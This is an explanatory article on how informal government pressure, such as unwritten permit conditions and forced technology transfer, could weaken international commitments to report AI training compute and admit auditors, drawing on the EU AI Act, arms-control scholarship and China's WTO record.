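# Can informal pressure hollow out international commitments to report AI training compute and admit outside auditors?

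## What have states promised about AI compute and outside audits, and what is an informal condition?

Training a large AI model takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations, run on thousands of specialised chips, often for months. Governments and researchers have proposed agreements under which states would report how much computing power goes into training the largest models and let outside auditors check the reports. As of December 2026, no binding worldwide agreement of this kind exists. The closest is the European Union's AI Act, a regional law that requires companies to report large training runs and open their models to examination. Beyond Europe, there are political statements and some understandings between governments, most of them a few weeks or months old.

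Trade and arms-control officials already know that a government can accept a duty in writing and then make it slow or expensive to carry out, through officials who put nothing on paper. For example, a foreign company might hear that its licence would come sooner if it shared some technology, or an inspector's visa might take four months. Negotiators of a wider agreement on AI would face the same problem. How far such pressure can hollow out a promise depends on what the promise covers and whom it binds, and most existing commitments cover little and bind few.

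### Training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP (floating-point operation), roughly one addition or multiplication. Official documents sometimes mix up this total with computing speed, according to Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*, a German guide to the EU rules.

Developers can estimate it in two ways, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a formula for each. The first starts from the design of the model:

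C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute, P is the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model that training sets) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model processes in training. The 6 comes from the way such models learn. Passing one token forward through the network takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working backwards to correct the parameters takes about four more. Meta's Llama 3 405B makes a convenient example, because the company published both numbers: 405 billion parameters and about 15.6 trillion tokens. So

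C ≈ 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

The Austrian regulator RTR puts the model at the same figure, as Digital Magazin reports.

The second formula starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the time they run in seconds, H their peak speed, and U the average share of that peak they reach. One of the Commission's examples is an image generator that took 200,000 chip-hours on chips that peak at 300 trillion operations per second and ran at half that speed. Multiplying 200,000 × 3,600 × (3 × 10^14) × 0.5 gives about 10^23 FLOP. This second formula is more useful for checking a report from outside, because chips leave purchase records and draw electricity, while only the developer knows P and D unless it publishes them. Setting U to 1 gives the most that a known set of chips could have computed in a known time.

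Regulators use compute thresholds, amounts of training compute above which a developer must report or undergo an audit, because the model capabilities that worry them are hard to write into a rule. The European Commission judged that it could not draw up a precise list of the capabilities that would bring a model under the Act. Training compute combines the size of the model and the amount of data in one figure, which developers can estimate fairly easily. A company also has to reserve chips before a big training run begins, so it can tell a regulator that a model will cross the threshold before the model exists, whereas capabilities can be tested only once there is a model to test.

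The Commission concedes in its own guidelines that training compute is an imperfect proxy. A very efficient model can reach dangerous abilities with less compute than an inefficient one just over the threshold, and a fixed threshold becomes outdated. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, which dated from 2023 and which tens of models were about to pass. The Commission had not committed to doing so.

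Under the guidelines, a developer must count the computation that produced its private synthetic data, including discarded samples. It may leave out failed experiments, safety testing, and the training of any "parent" model used in distillation, the technique of training one model on another's outputs. The estimate need only be accurate to within 30%, so a developer that honestly reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP may have used 1.04 × 10^25, which is over the EU's main threshold. This is tolerable when one regulator applies one rule, but between rival states each of these choices would give a party room to report a low number without lying.

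### Who reports, who checks, and who owes what

A declaration is a state's or developer's own report of its chips, data centres or training runs. An outside audit is an examination of a developer, a model or a data centre by people whom neither the developer nor its government controls.

That last condition excludes much of what governments already do. China's binding rules on generative AI let regulators inspect training data and algorithms. But they give no independent evaluator a continuing role inside a lab while a model is in development, the analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express. A newer Chinese framework asks developers to validate safety during training, but it is only guidance. Zhao contrasts China's approach with a proposal by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American developer Anthropic, to put an independent evaluator inside the lab with the access of an employee. US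 law does not require that either. Inspection by a country's own regulator may be enough for that country, but it gives a rival government very little to rely on.

Commitments also differ in force. A binding commitment creates a legal duty under a treaty or a law, but a pledge does not, and dropping one harms at most the reputation of whoever made it. The EU's AI Act is law, while its Code of Practice for general-purpose models is voluntary, and companies can sign it to show that they comply with the Act. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign. Meta must still obey the Act, and according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, companies outside the Code must show by other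 adequate means that they comply.

The AI Act puts duties on companies, while a treaty would put them on states, including the host state, which is the state where the audited company or data centre is located. A host state outside Europe has promised nothing under the AI Act.

### The EU AI Act

Under the Commission's rule of thumb, a model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP that generates language, or makes images or video from text, will normally count as "general-purpose" under the Act. Its provider must then keep technical documentation and publish a summary of the training data. The law itself sets a higher threshold of 10^25 FLOP, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, which carries the text as amended to 27 July 2026. Above that threshold, the law presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" and so poses systemic risk, and the provider must test the model,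 reduce its risks, report serious incidents and secure it against theft. By the estimate above, Llama 3 405B used nearly four times that amount of compute. Article 51 also requires the Commission to amend the threshold when technology makes that necessary, but the July text still had the original number.

A provider can rebut the presumption, but the Act makes this hard. The provider bears the burden of proof. It may argue that its model does not match the most advanced ones, but it cannot rely on safeguards it has built or plans to build, and its duties continue while the Commission decides.

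The European Commission's *Article 52* page sets out the duty to report. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of it becoming known that the model will. Under the guidelines, the provider should estimate the training compute before the main training run starts. The notification gives the compute to two significant figures, such as "2.3 × 10^25 FLOP", and describes the method used to estimate it. If a provider fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can classify the model as having systemic risk on its own initiative and impose a fine. It must also publish a list of models with systemic risk, subject to the protection of trade secrets. The notification is a declaration in the sense above, but a fairly narrow one, because neither the figure nor the method has to reveal where the data centre is, which rival states would probably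 want to know.

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, prefers to begin with informal technical talks. The Commission can then demand documents and other information under Article 91. It first used this power in late August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as the 24th, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the 29th. One set of requests covered security, independent external evaluations and monitoring after release, and reportedly went to some developers of the most advanced models. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data.

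The AI Office can evaluate the model if the answers are insufficient or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. *Article 92*, as published by the European Commission, allows the Commission to appoint independent experts for the evaluation and to request access to the model, including its source code (the programs that define and run it). Each request must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the fines for refusal.

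The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) first made clear in July 2026 how deep the access can go. It extends to the model's weights (the values of its parameters after training, which are in effect the model itself) and to the infrastructure that hosts it. The Commission can ask for every level of access that the provider's own employees have, and more. It can also make the provider switch off logging of the evaluators' activity, to the extent needed to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality.

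The rules also include safeguards. The Commission must consider shared ownership, management and staff when judging whether an expert is independent, as well as contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. Experts must keep information secret and maintain security protocols, and a provider can object to an appointment if it gives reasons.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It can also require a provider to reduce risks, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. It is unclear how readily the Commission will use these powers against American companies while Washington objects. Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027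 to comply.

These rules are regional law, but they apply to any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. "Placing" includes downloads, cloud services and access over the internet. Providers from outside the Union must generally appoint a representative inside it. An American or Chinese developer may therefore have to declare a training run in Texas or Guizhou to the Commission. The EU's leverage comes from its control over market access, the permission and practical ability to sell, invest or operate in a country. A developer that keeps a model out of Europe has no such duty. If a foreign government forbids a company to hand over weights, the Commission can fine the company or bar the model from Europe, but the Act gives it no claim on that government and no right to enter a data centre abroad.

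A treaty with a broader membership, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, opened for signature in September 2024 under the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU. States that ratify it must protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law where AI is used, and assess risks to them. The treaty contains no compute threshold, no duty to declare training runs and no right of entry for foreign auditors.

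### Statements and understandings in 2026

Diplomacy on AI picked up during the summer. The G7 brought the heads of AI companies to its summit at Évian, and in July the UN convened its 193 member states in Geneva for the first session of a Global Dialogue on AI Governance (Brookings, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, 2026). National leaders made the first broad call for something like verification in September.

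On 21 September the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (Hindustan Times, 2026) counted 22 leaders behind it, including those of Germany, Canada, Australia, South Africa and Singapore, and the president of the European Commission. They want mandatory testing before release, and enough access for independent evaluators to assess the risks. The passage most relevant to compute agreements asks UN members to "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards and "enable verification" (quoted in Karadeglija, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*, 2026). The institution would also convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds, which have no figures attached.

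The statement uses the verb "explore", is not binding, and creates no agency. The United States, China, Britain and France are not among the signatories, and most of the developers that a verification body would have to examine are in the United States and China. At the UN General Assembly that week, President Trump rejected what he called a "globalist scheme" to control AI.

Canada has its own proposal, a "technology stability board". Its AI minister, Evan Solomon, described a body that would evaluate AI models before release, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. The board would be patterned on the Financial Stability Board, an international group that monitors the financial system and makes recommendations about it. With only that much authority, the board could ask for a declaration but not compel one. It may never be created. Global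 News (2026) reported that on 3 December Solomon would not say directly whether the plan had gone beyond theory.

After a summit in Washington in late September, the United States and China, the two countries that matter most, announced a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on risks and benefits. Associated Press' *China and the U.S. agree* (2026) found China's one-page statement light on detail. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) pointed out that the American fact sheet did not make clear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. ("Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI.) Such a channel is for reporting things that have already gone wrong, and neither government promised to report training runs in advance or to let anyone check.

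In November Trump and Xi Jinping met again, in China. Back in Washington, Trump told reporters that they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. There were no details on what the guardrails would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

According to the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who spoke on television, the presidents also agreed on that trip that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA reported that no written statement from the talks contains this agreement. An oral understanding may still guide what the two leaders do, but an auditor cannot test conduct against it, and a later government can deny its terms.

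### Informal conditions

An informal condition is a government demand that must be met in practice to get a benefit or approval, such as a building permit, a licence to sell, an export approval or a visa. The demand is not in the agreed text and usually not in any published rule.

It is normal for governments to set conditions. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires a company that wants to sell its model in Europe to declare its training compute and, on request, let evaluators in. Anyone can read that condition before deciding to enter the market. The Commission sends any demand for access in writing, with its legal basis and deadline, and a company that thinks the demand is unlawful can take the Commission to court. When a condition is informal, however, the company may learn what it must do only when it asks why its application has stalled, and it has no document to show a court, its own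 government or an auditor.

Not every unwritten arrangement is an informal condition. The Trump–Xi understanding on military decisions is unwritten, but as far as has been reported, no approval depends on it. Ordinary delay does not qualify either. A permit office with two clerks and a thousand applications is slow for everyone, and nobody is using the delay to get something. Outsiders can find it impossible to tell such an office from one that is waiting for a concession, however, and a government that attaches conditions has good reason to keep it that way.

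An informal condition can damage a promise about compute and audits in three ways.

An informal condition can block access without an official refusal. The host state delays the auditors' visas, holds their equipment at customs, or requires a security clearance that it doesn't grant until the company or the auditors' home government gives way on some other matter. A short delay may be enough to undermine an audit of AI training, because a training run lasts months, and once it has finished the chips are used for other work and the operator may delete its logs.

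Informal pressure can also put companies that comply honestly at a disadvantage. From a truthful declaration, officials learn which company is running a very large model and therefore has something worth asking for. If demands tend to follow declarations, developers will notice, and they can move the next run abroad, stay just under the threshold, or settle every doubtful question of counting in favour of the lower number. These responses make declarations less informative without anyone having to forge anything.

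The last effect is the most awkward for people who design audits, because it grows with the quality of the audit. A thorough audit needs source code, weights and access to the machines, which are what a competitor would most like to have. An official who wants them for a local firm can insist that a local "technical partner" sit in, or that copies stay on a server in the country. The audit then becomes a channel for forced technology transfer, in which a government makes handing over proprietary technology a condition of doing business. The EU's rules on independence and secrecy guard against leaks through the expert. They protect less against a host government that controls the building, the electricity and the staff's visas, because the Commission wrote them for evaluations without such a third party. Even the power to switch off logging, which is sensible in an EU evaluation, could leave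 a developer elsewhere unable to show what somebody had copied.

These effects reinforce one another. A developer that expects to lose control of its source code in an audit will fight the audit with its own lawyers and delays. The auditors then don't get access, and the host government can truthfully blame the company.

### The power-permit case

In a hypothetical case, a host state has ratified a treaty that requires it to declare training runs above 10^25 FLOP and admit auditors selected by an international body. A foreign developer wants to expand the data centre it operates there for its next model, and needs a permit for more electrical power. At a meeting where nobody takes notes, an official tells the company's local manager that the company will get the permit only if it gives a local partner the model's source code.

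Neither the permit law nor the treaty mentions source code. If the company refuses, it will probably receive a letter about grid capacity, which may really be short. If it agrees, it will sign what looks like an ordinary licensing contract between two private firms. It could complain to the auditors, but it has other permits to renew in that country, and the only evidence is the manager's memory of a conversation.

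All three effects could follow. Without the electricity, the training run may never happen there, or may move to a country outside the treaty, where the auditors cannot go. The official learned how badly the company needed the electricity from its declaration of the compute it planned to use. Once the local partner has a claim to the code, it has a plausible reason to ask for a seat at the audit.

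Several important facts remain unknown. The official may have spoken for the ministry, or may have a private interest in the partner firm. Other foreign companies may or may not have heard the same demand. The permit office might have refused the application anyway. Meanwhile, the auditors have their visas and a date for their visit, and the host state can truthfully say that it has never turned an inspector away.

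## When does a government gain by signing a commitment and then obstructing it?

A host state that has never turned an inspector away keeps its standing as a treaty member and the benefits that come with it, perhaps access to advanced chips or a promise of restraint from its rivals. It may also have the source code. Some governments sign with little intention of complying. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, give the example of human-rights treaties, which a state may join to appease critics at home or abroad, though they think wilful breaches are rare. A government can also sign sincerely and later realize how much it could gain by obstructing.

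### What obstruction costs

In a simple model, a government gains from obstruction when

g > p × q × L

In this comparison, g is what the government gains by obstructing instead of complying, such as the source code in the power-permit case. The chance that others notice something wrong is p, and q is the chance that they can then prove the government responsible. L is what the government loses if they prove it, for instance through sanctions or expulsion from the agreement. The expected loss from obstruction is p × q × L.

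Suppose, for illustration, that g is 10, p is 0.6 and L is 50. If the host state openly refuses to admit auditors, nobody doubts who is responsible, so q is 1 and the expected loss is 0.6 × 1 × 50 = 30. That is three times the gain, so the government lets the auditors in. If an official instead makes an oral demand over a permit, q might be only 0.2. The expected loss is then 6, which is less than the gain of 10, so the government benefits from making the demand.

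| Conduct | p | q | L | Expected cost | Does it deter, if g = 10? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open refusal | 0.6 | 1 | 50 | 30 | Yes |
| Oral pressure | 0.6 | 0.2 | 50 | 6 | No |
| Oral pressure that everyone notices | 1 | 0.2 | 50 | 10 | No, it breaks even |
| Oral pressure, double the chance of proof | 0.6 | 0.4 | 50 | 12 | Yes |
| Oral pressure, double the penalty | 0.6 | 0.2 | 100 | 12 | Yes |

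Closer monitoring alone does not solve the problem. Even if every other party notices the stalled permit, the government at least breaks even, because usually nobody can show that the delay was deliberate. How much proof the accusers need depends on the law of attribution, the rules for deciding when an act counts as the act of a state.

The expected loss also affects the decision to sign. A government outside the treaty can make the same demands of foreign companies without risking any treaty penalty. A government that plans to keep making them gains by joining if the benefits of membership exceed p × q × L plus the burden of the duties it does carry out. A treaty that offers generous benefits but makes obstruction hard to prove will therefore attract some insincere members.

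### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that unproven suspicion does a government no harm, but suspicion can damage its reputation. Companies may build their next data centre elsewhere, and other governments may become reluctant to make deals. Suppose that suspicion without proof means a loss of 10 for the government. The expected loss from oral pressure is then 0.6 × (0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 10) = 10.8, which is just enough to deter it. Signing can also make other states react more strongly to the same conduct. Chayes and Chayes argue that a Soviet missile-defence system would have drawn a limited American response without the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, but broad hostility if built in breach of it.

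The model also treats the government as a single decision-maker, which leaves out domestic politics. In the power-permit case, an official with a private stake in the partner firm might collect the gain while the foreign ministry bears the loss. A penalty large enough to deter the ministry might have no effect on the official, and the ministry might not know about the demand.

Finally, the calculation omits wrongful findings. Outsiders may mistake an understaffed permit office for deliberate obstruction. If an honest state runs a 10% risk of a wrongful finding, its expected loss is 5. It would lose 6 by obstructing through oral pressure, so honesty leaves it only 1 better off. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) reaches the same result for arms control, where a deal is harder to sustain when false alarms are more likely, because a state that complies may be punished anyway.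 This is a reason to prefer better proof to heavier penalties, because doubling L also doubles an honest state's expected loss from a wrongful finding.

### Do states break their promises on purpose?

Scholars disagree about how often governments make this kind of calculation. Chayes and Chayes assume that states tend to comply with treaties, though they admit that nobody can prove it with statistics. For example, it is hard to weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They give three reasons for their assumption. Officials follow established rules because weighing the pros and cons afresh each time takes a lot of work. States have usually shaped the treaty to suit their interests. And governments feel some obligation to keep agreements, or they would not negotiate them so carefully.

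On this view, most apparent breaches come from ambiguous wording, a lack of capacity, or the time that social and economic change takes. Capacity matters most when a treaty binds states but is meant to change private conduct. To cut sulphur dioxide emissions, for example, a state must pass laws, write regulations and enforce them on power stations and drivers. Critics call those who hold this view the managerial school, because they prefer clearer rules, technical help and transparency to punishment.

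The managerial school would predict that many early declarations of training compute will be late or wrong, because ministries will not know how many chips their companies own and parties will count synthetic data or failed training runs differently. It would also predict that the declarations will improve with guidance.

Some of the examples in *On Compliance* look less innocent. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) prohibits import quotas. When American steelmakers pressed the Nixon administration for protection from Japanese competition, US trade lawyers invented a "voluntary restraint agreement", under which private Japanese producers limited their own sales to the United States. The US government imposed no quota, though the producers might well have expected one if they had refused. Chayes and Chayes leave open whether this broke the GATT. The arrangement was very close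 to an informal condition, and the lawyers designed it to get around a rule they understood.

*Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) is the main reply to the managerial school. Downs and his colleagues argue that states can have an excellent record of compliance because they promise little, just as a school orchestra that cuts its rehearsals can still make few mistakes if it switches to easier music. They measure a treaty's depth by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. By that standard, some famous agreements were shallow. The interim agreement from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, for example, froze the number of land-based long-range missile launchers, but the United States was building none and the Soviet Union was allowed to finish those it had begun.

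Deeper commitments need the threat of more punishment to sustain them. Downs and colleagues show why with a model of two countries that each start with tariffs of 100% and agree to equal cuts. If one cheats, the other suspends the deal for a number of periods. Both value the next period at 95% of the present one. Sustaining a 5% cut then requires the threat of a two-period suspension. Even the threat of permanent suspension cannot sustain a cut deeper than 37.19%, because the temptation to cheat rises faster than the treaty's benefits as cuts deepen. These figures depend on the model's assumptions and do not apply to AI, but the relationship between depth and punishment probably does.

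The cheater must lose at least as much from the punishment as it gained by cheating, however much or little it harmed anyone else. When detection and proof are certain, L must be at least as large as g. For oral pressure in the illustrative example, p × q is 0.12, so L must be more than eight times g. Governments rarely agree to penalties that severe. As Downs and colleagues explain for trade, leaders expect that they will one day need to breach an agreement themselves, when some industry demands protection, so they set penalties high enough to stop constant cheating but low enough to leave themselves that option.

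This side of the dispute, known as the enforcement school, would therefore expect near-perfect compliance with a shallow duty on compute, such as passing on figures that companies already give their own regulators. That compliance would be weak evidence that the same states would let a rival's auditors into a data centre during a training run. Obstruction should be worst around the largest models, where there is most to gain. The managerial school predicts that clearer forms and more staff will shorten the delays. The enforcement school has the better explanation if delays fall mainly on companies with valuable technology and end when they hand it over.

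The history of oil tanker regulation, which both schools cite in their favor, suggests that the design of a duty matters as much as help or punishment. From 1954 to 1978, international rules limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea, and discharges ran from three to thirty times the legal limit. The rules then changed to require separate ballast tanks, and compliance became almost perfect, although the tanks were expensive and took up cargo space. Managerial scholars credit transparency. Downs and colleagues point out that ports could also detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost the operator about $20,000 a day. Both explanations are plausible, but the new rule also made violations much easier to prove, because an inspector in port could see whether a ship had the tanks and didn't have to establish what its crew had done in mid-ocean.

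### When an honest state obstructs

A government may also obstruct inspectors when it has nothing forbidden to hide. Coe and Vaynman model a state that might secretly arm and a rival that wants to check. Any deal has to meet two requirements. The chance of detecting a violation must be high enough to deter cheating; call this minimum T₁. But inspectors also learn other things, such as where a base is weak. Above some level of openness, T₂, the rival would do better to exploit what it has learned than to keep the deal. Monitoring at level T can therefore support an agreement only if

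T₁ ≤ T ≤ T₂

If T₁ is higher than T₂, no level of monitoring works, and the two states keep arming even though a deal would save them both money. If openness revealed only whether the states were complying, a workable deal would always exist, even with imperfect monitoring.

Coe and Vaynman's starkest case is Iraq, which had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but went on blocking inspectors. It blocked them almost entirely at sites tied to Saddam Hussein's personal safety, including his palaces and the offices of the security service that both concealed weapons work and protected him. He had good reason to worry, because the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and in 2003 the United States invaded. Coe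 and Vaynman conclude that there would have been no war without this trade-off between proving disarmament and protecting Saddam. That claim is hard to test, but recordings of Saddam's meetings support their account of his motive.

In the earlier model, g can be a secret the state keeps, and for Saddam keeping it outweighed any penalty. Iraq also shows the danger of adverse inference, a rule that lets a decision-maker assume the worst when a party withholds evidence or access. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that an AI agreement could treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of violation, as nuclear non-proliferation practice does. Such a rule would raise the penalty for obstruction, but it would also have condemned Iraq, which had no weapons.

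Negotiators can sometimes soften the trade-off. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then realised that it did not want Soviet inspectors in its most sensitive factories. The 1987 treaty limited where inspectors could go. At the one production plant open to continuing checks, a sensor showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the details of other missiles. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* points out that even a perfect sensor is useless if the rivals do not want a deal.

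### How AI data centres compare

How severe the trade-off is depends partly on the technology. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) rated 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves on how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses and how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Military and civilian uses of nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, but the technology has few uses, so states could accept intrusive inspections that revealed little about the rest of their armed forces. Drones and cyber weapons are also hard to tell apart from civilian technology, but they are widely used. Inspectors would need to see a lot, and whatever they saw would expose other secrets. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone". The only agreement they found there was the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification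 problems.

They expect military AI to end up in the dead zone too, and they suggest regulating what states do with it instead of what they possess. AI was not one of their 24 technologies, so this is an extrapolation. Their prediction also concerns limits on military uses, whereas a duty to report training compute covers only how much a state has computed. An auditor who has to count every large training run doesn't need to know which ones are for the army. If the treaty exempts military models, though, the auditor does have to check that a run declared as military really is.

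The naval limits of the 1920s and 1930s may be a closer comparison. According to Coe and Vaynman, the great powers could limit large warships without inspections because spies could see a battleship under construction for years. Spies could not see small excesses in tonnage, but governments thought these hardly mattered. Downs and colleagues judge the limits less favorably. One Japanese cruiser exceeded its announced size by 20%, two American aircraft carriers were about 3,000 tons over their limit, and the United States missed most of Japan's violations. A state can learn roughly what a rival is investing in chips and electricity, much as it could once count warships, but it cannot see from outside how much of that capacity went into training one model.

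Cooperating with an outside audit exposes much more than reporting training compute does. A count of chips and a record of their running time give away relatively little. An audit of the model itself may require access to weights and source code, and the building auditors visit may also hold other companies' data or work done for an intelligence agency. A state could therefore fully keep its promise to report compute and still have strong reasons to obstruct outside audits.

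Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, are more hopeful about data centres than Vaynman and Volpe are about military AI. They judged in 2025 that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computation, but could after about five years of serious effort. One of their schemes combines special monitoring hardware with a data centre that both sides have checked, where software could examine sensitive material without showing it to the other side. This applies the idea behind the missile sensor to computation. Baker and colleagues also think such methods could work, but expect that cheats could get round the technical ones until research and infrastructure improve substantially.

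Harack and colleagues design their checks for a "covert adversary", a party that cheats whenever it can avoid being caught. Their hardware could make a false declaration more likely to be detected and proven. It would do much less about the official in the power-permit case, because the demand for source code is not made through a chip.

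## What became of China's promise not to demand technology in return for market access?

For decades, foreign companies in China have described demands like the one in the power-permit case. China promised in 2001 not to make such demands, as one of the conditions for joining the World Trade Organization (WTO), which administers most of the world's trade rules and hears disputes about them. Disputes over that promise have since led to confidential surveys, two WTO complaints, a tariff war, a new Chinese law and two further agreements, but no tribunal has ruled on whether China broke it.

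### The promise of 2001

China once openly demanded technology in return for market access. Qin (2019), in *Forced Technology Transfer and the US–China Trade War*, traces the demand to the "market for technology" policy of the early reform years. The government wanted foreign-owned factories to export what they made, but it let investors sell inside China if they brought advanced technology. The foreign investment laws stated the policy, and officials reviewed every contract to import technology.

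Section 7.3 of China's accession protocol, set out in the WTO's *Accession of the People's Republic of China* (2001), formally ended that policy. It requires China to ensure that no national or local authority makes an approval to import or invest depend on "performance requirements of any kind", including the use of local parts, research carried out in China and "the transfer of technology". China also agreed not to enforce contract terms that impose such requirements. According to Qin, no other country has accepted this duty within the WTO.

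The protocol also addresses unwritten rules. China undertakes to enforce only trade measures it has published, and to publish even the "informal" criteria behind its technical standards. Companies may appeal administrative decisions to an impartial tribunal "without penalty". An investor who received an oral demand therefore had a clear rule to cite and, in theory, could complain safely.

China did rewrite its laws, and a year after joining the WTO it told a WTO committee that it had removed compulsory technology transfer from its three main foreign investment laws (Stewart, Dwyer and colleagues, 2007, *China's Laws, Regulations and Practices in the Areas of Technology Transfer*). Stewart and his colleagues, American trade lawyers working on a US government grant, found that many industrial policies still "encouraged" transfer. American businesses complained to them that "encouraged" often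 meant "required". Qin also thinks officials could easily continue the old policy, because foreign investment still needed approval and the official investment catalogue favoured projects with advanced technology.

China had broken a similar promise before, through a published policy. In 1992 it agreed with the United States to stop using policies that replaced imports with domestic goods, but two years later it published a car policy that required local parts. After China joined the WTO in 2001, a published rule like that would have been easy to challenge there, so an official who still wanted foreign technology had good reason to ask for it orally.

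### How a demand reaches a company

The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) has made the most detailed allegations. It describes oral instructions that leave no written record and are therefore, in words Qin quotes, "almost impossible to prosecute".

Other demands allegedly come through ordinary regulatory procedures. A foreign company in China may need permission to invest or to sell a product, and it may have to answer questions in an antitrust investigation or a national security review. USTR says that agencies used these procedures to obtain formulas, designs, databases and source code that they had no legitimate regulatory need for, and that officials could then pass to Chinese competitors. A company that has already built a factory has little choice, because it could lose the factory and access to the whole market if it refuses.

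A third group of complaints concerns joint ventures, which a foreign investor and a local firm own together. In many industries, China allowed foreigners to invest only through joint ventures. The foreign partner must usually share whatever technology the joint factory needs, and the local partner may later become a competitor. The local partner may also ask for more technology than that, because the government has told it to. Qin considers it practically impossible for outsiders to tell whether such a demand comes from the government or the firm's own commercial interest.

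Cloud computing is the closest of these industries to AI. By American and European accounts, China in effect barred foreign providers from offering the most common cloud services directly, and required them to contract with a licensed Chinese company and transfer their technology to it for a fee or a share of the revenue.

Much of this was legal. International law generally allows countries to limit foreign ownership, and section 7.3 does not mention joint ventures. Qin therefore distinguishes between poor enforcement and a lack of rules. If an agency demands source code as a condition of a licence, or pushes a local partner to demand it, the rule is clear but hard to enforce. If technology reaches a partner simply because the two firms run a plant together, and China never promised to open that industry to full foreign ownership, China has broken no rule. Better evidence would help enforce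 the rule against agencies' demands, but only a new agreement would address technology transfer through joint ventures.

### The American findings of 2018

USTR opened an investigation in August 2017 under Section 301 of the US Trade Act of 1974, which lets the government penalise foreign trade practices that it finds unreasonable. It held a public hearing in October and received about 70 written submissions from companies, trade associations, law firms and academics. China's commerce ministry refused USTR's request for consultations and called the investigation "not objective".

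USTR reported in March 2018 that China used ownership limits and approval procedures to pressure American companies into transferring technology. It also found that Chinese licensing rules kept those companies from licensing their technology on market terms, that China directed purchases of American technology firms, and that it supported theft through computer networks. Only the first finding concerns informal conditions on market access. Public debate often calls all four "forced technology transfer", although a company that is hacked has not agreed to transfer anything.

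The procedure's obvious weakness was that USTR collected the accusations, judged them and advised on the penalty, and nobody cross-examined the companies. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Tricks of the Trade* (2018), the president responded by ordering USTR to consider higher tariffs and to bring a case at the WTO. From July 2018, the United States placed extra tariffs on more than half of its imports from China, and China retaliated. A WTO panel found in 2020 that the American tariffs broke trade rules.

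### What companies say in confidence

Few foreign companies were willing to testify by name because they feared retaliation, so USTR relied partly on confidential surveys by business associations. European companies gave similar answers. In a 2018 survey by the European Union Chamber of Commerce in China, 19% of the 532 companies that responded said they had felt compelled to transfer technology in exchange for market access. Gunter reports in *China in the WTO* that the share was 16% in both 2020 and 2021.

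The fall from 19% to 16% may not reflect a real change. Even if the Chamber had drawn its respondents at random, a result from 532 companies could be off by about three percentage points in either direction. About 40% of the companies that took part over nine years did so only once, so the firms counted in one year's percentage may be largely different from those counted in the next.

It is harder to say how far the percentages are from the truth, because the likely errors go in opposite directions. Companies with a grievance may be more likely to respond. If 10% of members had come under pressure and they were twice as likely as the others to answer, the survey would show 18%. But fear can also lead companies to hide pressure, even on an anonymous form. If 30% had come under pressure and half of those hid it, the survey would show 15%. The Chamber's survey also probably misses companies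 that refused a demand and never entered the market, since they are unlikely to be members. Its figures are good evidence that the complaint was common among European firms, but they are not precise enough to show whether a tenth of those firms came under pressure or a third.

The surveys' wording also leaves the source of pressure unclear, since a manager can feel compelled by an official, by a partner, or by knowing that a rival has already agreed. An anonymous answer gives no name, date or project that China could investigate or a tribunal could test. In the previous section's model of obstruction, surveys raise p, the chance that others notice a problem, much more than q, the chance that they can prove who was responsible.

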